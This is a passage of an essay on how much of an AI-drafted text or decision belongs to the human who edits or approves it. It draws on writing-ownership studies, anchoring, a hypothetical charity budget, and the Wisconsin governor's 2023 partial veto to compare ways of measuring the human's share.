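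The loss of ideas matters most for the charity. A director who gives the system two pages of priorities and gets back a finished budget is in the same position as a participant who gave it an outline. Turning an outline into an essay means choosing examples, deciding which point deserves more space and dropping what doesn't fit. The participants seem to have noticed that the system made those choices.

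In *Whodunit?*, Sharma and Mehler (2025) had sixty people produce emails and stories, either by starting the text themselves and letting an AI tool refine it or by starting from an AI draft. Those who started the text themselves felt more ownership. *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024) similarly found that people felt less ownership of essays and stories when ChatGPT was the main writer than when they were.

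*PEERPEN* (Kim, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool designed to help volunteers answer distressed people in online mental health communities. It can either draft a reply or suggest changes to one the volunteer has written. In interviews with 15 users, several who had started from the tool's draft described themselves as proofreaders rather than authors. One said it would have worked better if he had written something first and the tool had cleaned it up. Another did that and called the result a roughly equal effort between herself and the AI.

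Kim and colleagues suggest that the order of the contributions matters more than their proportion. Fifteen interviews cannot establish that, and an earlier experiment shows that the amount a person writes matters too. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2024) had 32 people produce stories of 150 to 200 words. GPT-3.5 wrote three of the stories from prompts whose length the researchers controlled.

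| What the participant wrote | Average felt ownership, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| A prompt of 3 words | 1.96 |
| A prompt of 50 to 100 words | 3.95 |
| A prompt of 150 to 200 words | 4.65 |
| The whole story, without AI | 6.31 |

Longer prompts contained more of the plot and took more thought. But people still felt much less ownership when they wrote a prompt as long as the story than when they wrote the story themselves, and even longer prompts in a second experiment did not increase ownership further. More detailed instructions therefore seem to increase people's sense of ownership only up to a point.

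Much of the remaining research compares AI help with no help, so it cannot show what a right to amend adds. *Delegated Minds* (Rose, Coors and Weinmann, 2026), an experiment with 138 people, found that those who wrote with an AI assistant felt less ownership of the text, and that this explained why they also felt less responsible for it. A director who feels that the budget is the system's may likewise feel less responsible for it, although her trustees will still hold her to it.

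A feeling of ownership can also affect what people do. In *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), 470 people either wrote personal goals or received goals that a language model wrote for them. The model's goals were better on a standard checklist for goals, but people felt less committed to them. According to *Write the bad first draft yourself*, 73 per cent of those who wrote their own goals had acted on at least two of them two weeks later, compared with 47 per cent of those who received the model's. A charity might therefore get more from a slightly worse budget if its director is determined to carry it out.

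### How much of the draft survives

Felt ownership can rise while a person's contribution falls, but in *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), people felt less ownership of what they wrote with AI suggestions. In the study, 176 people wrote an email alone, a proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an AI writing coach. Each suggestion was at most one sentence long and appeared only when the writer asked for it. Writers could ignore it, or accept it and edit it. Ownership was still 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email on a seven-point scale, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. Some of the difference may come from the tasks, since a person may feel differently about a proposal and an email even if she writes both alone.

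Zhang and colleagues also had the system imitate the writing style of half the participants, using a sample from each. This raised their sense of ownership by 0.43 points and the share of AI text in the final documents by about five percentage points, from roughly 30 per cent. If authorship is contribution, these participants felt more ownership even though their authorship had decreased. A system that learned to write budgets in the director's style might likewise make her feel that a budget was more her own without giving her any more say over the figures.

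*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of editing AI drafts. In the study, 81 people worked on texts in which a personal voice matters, such as wedding vows and apologies. Participants supplied the details for every text. They wrote some alone and edited AI drafts of the others for at least two minutes each, with no limit on what they could change. The researchers then compared the results using a computer model that recognises authors by their style.

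Editing moved the drafts about half a standard deviation towards the person's own style. It moved them more towards that person's style than towards other people's, so participants were doing more than removing phrases that sounded like a machine. But the edited texts remained much closer to the AI system's style than to their editors' own. A person's edited vows even resembled other people's edited texts more than they resembled what she wrote alone. Yet participants rated the edited texts just as true to their style as the texts they had written themselves.

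The style model's result is a reason not to treat rewriting as proof of authorship, though the model may pick up habits that no human reader would care about, and wedding guests might find the edited vows entirely convincing. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), a lawyer said, "I rewrite all communication generated by AI so I own it". The lawyer may well own it in the sense of taking responsibility for it, but whether the words are now the lawyer's depends on how many of the system's words remain.

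People who edit an AI draft often keep most of its wording. In Gero and colleagues' experiment, people who received an AI draft changed it more than others changed their own prose, but roughly nine in ten of the draft's five-word sequences survived, according to *Write the bad first draft yourself*. *Ai.llude* (2024), a study of a story-writing tool, found that writers felt less ownership the more AI text their stories contained, although the link was weak.

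In a budget, the figures matter more than the wording. A director who keeps nearly all of the system's sentences but chooses the figure herself may still have made the main decision, unless the draft influenced her choice.

### Opinions and medical replies

Drafts can influence the content of what people write as well as its style. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had a writing assistant set up to argue for one side, whose suggestions they could take or ignore. The posts written with the assistant leaned towards its side, as did the writers' answers to a later survey about social media. Draxler and colleagues cite a study by Bhat and others in which suggestions affected what people wrote even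 when the suggestions did not match their opinions.

The survey result means that a post may match what its writer now thinks even though its position came from the assistant. The same is true of a director's figure when the system's reasons have persuaded the director. Some of the writers may have accepted a good argument, as they might have done when reading a newspaper. But people who read a newspaper column usually know that its author is trying to persuade them, whereas someone who accepts a suggested end to a sentence may think they are only saving some typing.

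Doctors who edit AI-drafted replies to patients have more expertise and more reason to be careful. In *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen et al., 2024), six cancer doctors answered simulated messages, both on their own and by editing GPT-4 drafts. The median length was 34 words for the doctors' own replies, 169 for the drafts, and 160 for the edited replies. The edited replies were also closer in content to the drafts than to what doctors wrote alone.

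The doctors were free to amend the drafts, but the drafts still mostly determined what their replies contained. This influence isn't necessarily bad, since a patient may welcome an explanation that a busy doctor would have left out.

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025) used a simulation to test whether doctors catch mistakes in AI-drafted replies to patients. Twenty doctors reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained planted errors. On average the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and they sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited. The other missed errors went out in drafts that the doctors had edited, so an edit somewhere in a reply is poor evidence that the doctor checked the rest.

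None of these experiments compares editing a draft with only approving or rejecting it. The opinion and cancer studies compare people who had AI text with people who had none, and every doctor in the error study could edit. The experiments show that a draft still influences people who can edit it, but not how much being able to edit reduces that influence.

### Anchoring, omissions and effort

A draft can steer its editor in several ways, which call for different remedies. One is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median answer was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among people who saw 65, even though they knew that the wheel had nothing to do with Africa.

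The director knows her charity much better than most people know the membership of the United Nations, so the draft should influence her less. Suppose it moves her a quarter of the way from the figure she would have chosen alone toward the draft's figure. If she would have chosen 50, she types 60 after seeing a draft at 90 and 40 after seeing a draft at 10, and in either case she would feel that she had corrected the draft thoroughly.

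Reluctance to make an effort produces a different pattern. A director who wants 50 but won't bother to correct an error of 10 points or less leaves any draft between 40 and 60 alone. Once she opens the spreadsheet, though, typing 50 is no harder than typing 60. Effort therefore explains why people leave small errors in place, while anchoring explains why they only partly correct large ones. The charity could test which is happening by giving the director practice drafts at 90 and 10, with no reasons attached. The drafts are anchoring her if she changes them to 60 and 40 rather than changing both to 50.

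People who used the editor that Zhang and colleagues built reported a lighter workload and made fewer edits with its suggestions than when they wrote alone, but they did not finish any sooner. Zhang and colleagues think they may have spent the time on larger decisions about content instead of wording. That would be good for a budget, where the larger decisions matter most. But a draft can fail to save effort when it is far from what a person wants. One *PeerPen* user found that the tool's replies matched neither her voice nor what she would have said, and it saved her no effort.

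Omissions are harder to deal with because they leave nothing on the page to correct. The director can see and object to a figure of 90 for the programme, but if the draft has no line for replacing the boiler, no cell in the spreadsheet looks wrong. She will notice only if she compares the budget with something outside it, such as her memory, last year's accounts or the caretaker's complaints. Two *PeerPen* users pointed out an omission of this kind. They would have drawn on their own experiences to relate to a distressed stranger, which the tool could not do, but its fluent replies looked complete without any personal experience.

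Drafts also include things that a person would have left out. Other *PeerPen* users said its suggestions reminded them to ask the stranger a question or offer practical advice. An AI draft may include the boiler when the director would have forgotten it. Comparing her own list with the system's is useful mainly because they omit different things, and she loses that advantage if she never makes her own.

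### Writing first and other remedies

The essay experiment suggests that writing an outline before seeing a draft is not enough to preserve felt ownership, since the people who lost the most had all written their own outlines. Writing a rough version of the whole text preserved it much better among the professionals who drafted by hand and then used AI. A full draft leaves the system fewer choices to make than an outline does.

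Making people insert suggestions by hand has a smaller effect. Lehmann, Markert and colleagues (2022), in *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation*, compared text that writers added themselves from a list with text that the system added automatically. Joshi and Vogel (2026), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, report that writers in that study felt more ownership when they added the text themselves. But the writers in *Who Owns the Text?* also had to accept every sentence, and they still felt about a point less ownership than when they wrote alone. Accepting suggestions one at a time may give writers more ownership than having them added automatically, but much less than writing alone.

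Joshi and Vogel made short prompts tedious to submit. People had to hold down a button for up to a minute or move a slider up and down as many as 225 times if their prompt had fewer than 150 words. The 29 participants wrote longer prompts and felt more ownership of the resulting stories, but they also found the task more frustrating. Everyone used an ordinary submit button first, so practice may explain part of the gain. In a second experiment with 30 people, the system suggested ways to expand the prompts. The prompts became longer still, but ownership did not rise further. Longer prompts apparently add less to ownership when the system supplies the ideas.

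*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested several other obstacles. Participants' sense of ownership rose most with "Write by Yourself" and "Elenchus", which is named after the Socratic method of questioning. They said ownership depended on whose ideas and thinking had shaped a text as well as on who had typed it. Writers disagree about which of these matters more. In *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025), one said that ideas were the core of writing and remained hers even if ChatGPT organised them, while another felt most ownership over the sentences. Accepting an AI draft of their own argument might therefore take away nearly all of the second writer's sense of ownership but little of the first's.

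Nearly all of these remedies aim at the feeling of ownership, and a remedy can raise that feeling without weakening the draft's influence, as imitating the writer's style did. A charity that cares about the decision should choose remedies by how they affect the budget. The figure the director writes down before opening the draft helps the charity interpret her approval, and it can also help her resist anchoring. If she wrote down 50 and is about to approve 60, she can look in the draft for a reason for the extra ten points, and change the figure back if there isn't one. Listing everything the budget has to pay for, also before she opens the draft, would help her notice if it left out the boiler.

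## Can the human's share be measured?

If the charity keeps the director's own figure, the system's draft and the final budget, someone will want to turn them into a percentage, such as "60 per cent human". Researchers have tried to calculate such shares from the information a person supplies, the amount of text she changes, and the credit other people give her. A useful measure should at least give a high score to someone who changes the most important thing in a document, as the governor of Wisconsin did in 2023 by deleting 42 characters from a sentence.

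### A veto that added 400 years

Most American governors can strike whole items from a spending bill. Wisconsin's constitution has gone further since 1930 by letting the governor approve such a bill "in whole or in part". According to CSG Midwest's *Extent of Wisconsin governors' veto authority again in hands of voters* (2026), this wording has allowed governors to strike single letters, numbers and punctuation marks. In 1990, voters banned striking letters to make new words, and in 2008 they banned combining parts of several sentences to make a new one.

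Wisconsin caps how much money a school district may raise for each pupil. In his draft of the 2023–25 budget, Governor Tony Evers proposed lifting the cap by $350 in the first year and $650 in the second, then raising it with inflation. The legislature replaced this with $325 in each of the two years and no increase afterwards. Its bill applied the increase to "the 2023–24 school year and the 2024–25 school year". *Governor's veto would provide annual $325 per pupil revenue limit increases*, a page from the Wisconsin Association of School Boards, shows that Evers struck words and digits from that phrase until only "2023–2425" remained, so the cap would rise by $325 a year for 402 years instead of two. He made similar deletions in three other sections.

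Two taxpayers sued, arguing that 402 years cannot be a "part" of two years. In *LeMieux v. Evers* (2025), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the veto by four votes to three. The majority reasoned that the constitution does not limit how much a partial veto may change policy, as long as the remaining text is a complete and workable law on the same subject. The dissenters objected that the governor had created a law that the legislature never considered. In November 2026, 51 per cent of voters approved an amendment that stops governors from using the partial veto to introduce new taxes or fees (Redman, 2026, *Wisconsin voters pass two of three constitutional amendments*).

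Striking gave Evers more power than it would give the charity's director, who could turn a 90 into a 9 or a 0 by striking digits but never into a 50. But Evers could still use only what the legislature had written. He couldn't restore his link to inflation, because the bill contained no words for it. So the legislature chose the $325 and Evers chose the end date. A good measure of his share should reflect how much that date matters.

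### Counting bits

Information theory measures how much uncertainty a message removes. One *bit* settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. More generally, learning that an event with probability *p* has happened provides log₂(1/*p*) bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4 and 3 bits for 1/8.

A director who picks one of eight drafts, each equally likely to be her choice, supplies 3 bits of information. If she can instead change one of ten budget lines to any of 32 equally likely values, there are 320 possible changes, so her change supplies log₂ 320, or about 8.3 bits.

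A yes or no supplies at most 1 bit, and it supplies that much only if both answers are equally likely. Suppose she approves 95 per cent of drafts. A yes then provides only 0.07 bits because everyone expected it, while a no provides 4.32. Her average answer provides

0.95 × 0.07 + 0.05 × 4.32 ≈ 0.29 bits

An edit is almost thirty times as informative as an approval on these figures, but only if she always edits. If she leaves 95 per cent of drafts alone and makes one of the 320 changes to the rest, she supplies 0.29 bits per draft by deciding whether to edit and another 0.05 × 8.3, or 0.42, by deciding what to change, for a total of about 0.7. If she approves every draft, she supplies no bits, even if she was allowed to edit.

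Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, used bits to calculate how much of a text comes from its user's instructions. Let *x* be what the person gives the system and *y* the text it produces. They first work out how surprising the text would be if the system had received no input, *I*(*y*) = −log *p*(*y*). They then work out how surprising it is given the input, *I*(*y*|*x*) = −log *p*(*y*|*x*). The person's share is the proportion of the surprise that her input removes:

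share = [*I*(*y*) − *I*(*y*|*x*)] / *I*(*y*)

Suppose the system, left to itself, would set the programme's share at 50 only once in 64 budgets, so that a 50 carries 6 bits of information. If the director writes "make this more cautious" and the chance rises to one in eight, 3 bits still come from the system, so she supplied half of the information. If she writes "set the share to 50" and the system always obeys, she supplied all of it. The formula measures how much more an instruction contributes when it leaves less open.

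To test the formula, Xie and colleagues had language models produce news articles, poems, and abstracts of papers and patents from different amounts of human material. The human share was highest when a model only polished a complete human text, and fell as the model worked from a summary, a title or just a subject. Human judges also compared 1,500 pairs of texts and agreed with the formula about which had the larger human contribution in 96 per cent of cases. This test was fairly easy, because the researchers included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 10 percentage points. They also scored real ChatGPT conversations. Of the two they present as examples, an editing request scored 93 per cent human and a piece of creative writing scored 16 per cent.

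However, the formula covers only what a person gives the system before it writes. It leaves out everything the director does once she has the draft, when being able to edit it matters. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that later editing and selection may count towards copyright authorship. They also warn against treating their score as a measure of creativity, and note that people might manipulate their input to raise it.

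*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) applies information theory to decisions instead of texts. Its main example is a weapon that finds and attacks targets with some human involvement. Douer and Meyer traced information through such systems, from the sensors to the final action, to estimate how much of the outcome depends on the person. They found that the human share is often low even when the person performs major functions, and concluded that a policy of keeping "humans in the loop" can mislead.

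A simple calculation in the same spirit shows why. Suppose an AI system recommends that a charity pay half of all applications for hardship grants, and an employee follows 95 per cent of its recommendations, whether to pay or to refuse. Someone who knows nothing about an application faces 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the charity will pay. Knowing the recommendation reduces this to 0.29 bits. By this measure, the employee accounts for 29 per cent of the uncertainty, even though she has full authority over every grant.

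The same calculation gives a perfect score to an employee who ignores the recommendations and tosses a coin. It gives 29 per cent both to the careful employee and to one who overrides one in twenty recommendations at random. Bits measure how unpredictable a person's choices are, whether they come from judgement or whim. They also undervalue people with firm principles. If everyone knows that the director always changes the programme's share to 50, she supplies no information when she changes the system's draft from 90 to 50.

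Douer and Meyer also discuss a measure that doesn't use probabilities. It gives a person a score of 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes that would have made her action decisive. If a budget needs three votes from five trustees and passes three to two, each supporter was decisive and scores 1. If it passes five to none, two other trustees would have had to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each scores 1/3. A director whose approval is always necessary scores 1 whether she rewrites a draft or only accepts it. The measure suits people who think genuine approval is enough for authorship, but it cannot show what a right to amend adds.

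The Wisconsin veto is an equally awkward case for measuring authorship in bits. An observer would need to list the vetoes Evers might have made and judge how likely each was. For example, Evers could have struck the 28 characters that mention the second school year, which would have ended the increase after one year. If the observer thought this veto and the actual one equally likely, they would carry the same number of bits, though one removes a year and the other adds 400. If the observer gave the 400-year veto one chance in a thousand, it would carry about 10 bits, but so would a typing error with the same probability.

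### Counting changed words

*Edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Changing 90 to 50 takes one substitution. Evers's veto of the sentence has an edit distance of 42, and the veto that would have cut the increase to one year has a distance of 28.

Translation researchers use a version of this measure called HTER, which counts the edits a person makes to a machine translation and divides them by the number of words in the corrected text. In a budget of 10,000 words, the director's change from 90 to 50 would score 0.01 per cent. If she replaced 6,000 words to improve the tone and left every figure alone, she would score 60 per cent.

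*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) explains that HTER is one of several measures of editing effort, and that some others record time or mental work. The paper is about audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen, where contributions go beyond the written words. A describer who moves a sentence into a pause between two lines of dialogue may greatly improve the film without changing a word.

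Political scientists compare texts in similar ways to trace the influence of people who amend laws. Hermansson and Cross (2016) built DocuToads, a program that compares two versions of a law and counts insertions, deletions, substitutions and moved passages. A simpler program would count a clause moved from article 3 to article 9 as one large deletion and one large insertion.

A law may also take wording from a bill that never passed. In *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (2015), Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp searched earlier bills for wording that ended up in the Affordable Care Act, the American health law of 2010. They used a method biologists had developed to compare genetic sequences. It adds points for matching words, subtracts points for mismatches and gaps, and finds the highest-scoring passages even if the rest of the two bills has nothing in common. It can show that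 a politician whose own bill failed had already proposed part of a law that passed.

These methods are good at finding where words came from. But in Wisconsin, every character of the final sentence came from the legislature's bill, so a program that looked for reused text would attribute the whole sentence to the legislature, including an end date that no legislator had proposed.

Counting separate changes is no better. The Wisconsin Legislative Reference Bureau's *Executive Partial Veto of 2023 Senate Bill 70* (2023) lists 457 partial vetoes of the state's main budget in 1991 and 51 in 2023. The totals do not show which governor changed policy more, because a 400-year extension and a small grant each count as one veto.

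Many changes may also mean that a draft was poor. In *Vibe Interventions*, Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026) had 300 people choose a goal, such as walking more, then gave most of them a small app that a language model built for that goal. Letting some of them ask for revisions had no detectable effect on how they rated the app, and those who revised more were less satisfied and felt less ownership. People probably revise more when the first version disappoints them, so the number of revisions partly measures their disappointment.

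Weighing each change by its effect would help separate large changes from small ones, but the effect often depends on what other people do later. If the charity has £200,000 of free funds, moving the programme's share from 90 to 50 percent redirects £80,000, while changing the tone redirects nothing. In the Wisconsin case, the cap would eventually rise by $130,650 per pupil instead of $650 if nobody changed the law. But the Wisconsin Supreme Court pointed out that the legislature could deal with the extension in its next budget. The veto would then have mattered for only a few years, although its wording and Evers's part in it would be the same. Money also can't measure changes to a letter of condolence, where the tone may matter more than anything else.

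### Asking other people

People can judge whether changing a figure matters more than changing the tone, but a count of edits doesn't distinguish between them. In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (2025), He and colleagues surveyed 155 office and professional workers about how much credit a writing partner deserves. The answers depended on the type of contribution, its amount, and who took the initiative, as Ahmed and colleagues also note. The director might therefore get more credit for choosing the programme's share than for correcting the grammar, for changing thirty lines than for changing one, and for raising a problem herself than for answering the system's question about it.

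He and colleagues also found that people gave an AI partner less credit than a human partner for an equivalent contribution. This is a problem for using such judgements as a measure. If the director made the same edits to two identical budget drafts, one written by a finance manager and the other by an AI system, observers might give her more credit for the budget that began with the AI, although she had done the same work on both.

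The main flaw of edit distance is that it measures only the amount of change. *Who Shaped What?* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that people do not judge creative contributions by the amount of human or AI activity alone. The paper presents Roop, a tool that links each step in editing a picture to the area it affected, so that creators can consider who shaped which part.

People's judgements also depend on what they can see. Someone who read only the final Wisconsin law would naturally think that the legislature had chosen the year 2425. The seven justices had the bill with the deletions marked, and none of them doubted that Evers had extended the increase, but they disagreed about whether the constitution allowed it. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI. A trace of how people and systems worked together can show where the AI's influence entered,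 but it cannot settle whether that influence was legitimate or who is responsible if it causes harm.

### What an outsider would need to see

An outsider can work out who did what in Wisconsin from the state's detailed records. Evers's first proposal and the legislature's bill are both public. Since 1973 the state has published partly vetoed laws with the rejected text still visible, and since 1995 it has shaded that text. The Wisconsin Legislature (2023) also published Evers's veto message, in which he said he wanted the increase to run through 2425 and objected that the legislature had neglected schools' long-term needs. The constitution requires each chamber's journal to name who voted for and against overriding a veto.

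The charity would need similar records of the draft as the system wrote it, each later version, and who proposed each change and why. The records should also show what the director was allowed to change and what would have happened if she had refused, since what her approval meant depends on both. They should be made as the work happens, because *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) found that people misremember what they made with AI and what they made without it.

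A record of the human's share should start before the first draft. Tracing the edits in a finished text can show who wrote each passage but not who shaped the aims behind it, as *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) argues. Suppose the director asks for a cautious budget, and the system asks whether she wants reserves for three months or six. She chooses six, and her choice affects forty lines of the later draft. If the system had offered six or nine, she might have chosen differently. In research summarised by *When No One Owns the Judgment*, AI systems had limited influence on the overall direction of a project but more on detailed requirements and small decisions, which users did not always notice. The charity should therefore keep the whole conversation, along with any instructions the software company gave the system.

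Even a complete list of changes may not show how a power shaped the text in advance. In a second case in 2025, Wisconsin's court unanimously held that the governor could not partly veto a bill that set aside no money. McCarthy (2025), in *Developments in the Governor's Partial Veto Authority*, explains that legislators can therefore protect a new programme by putting its funding in a separate bill. If they do, the governor's power has changed how they write laws even though he has struck nothing out. An outsider looking for a similar effect on the charity's drafts would need a record of what information the system had about the director's rights.

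A summary of the charity's records might look like this.

| Decision | First draft | Final budget | How it came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme's share | 90 | 60 | The director proposed 50, then moved to 60 after the system cited staff contracts |
| Reserves | Six months | Six months | The director chose from two options the system offered before drafting |
| Second site | Open | Not open | The director struck it because of the rent |
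| New boiler | Missing | £12,000 | The caretaker told the director, who added it |
| Wording | The system's | Mostly rewritten | The director changed the tone |

The table gives no overall percentage because calculating one would require weighing rewritten paragraphs against a spending decision such as the one about the boiler. The right weighting depends on why someone needs the percentage. A trustee who wants to know who decided how to spend the money can ignore the last row, while an examiner marking the director's prose would look mainly at that row.
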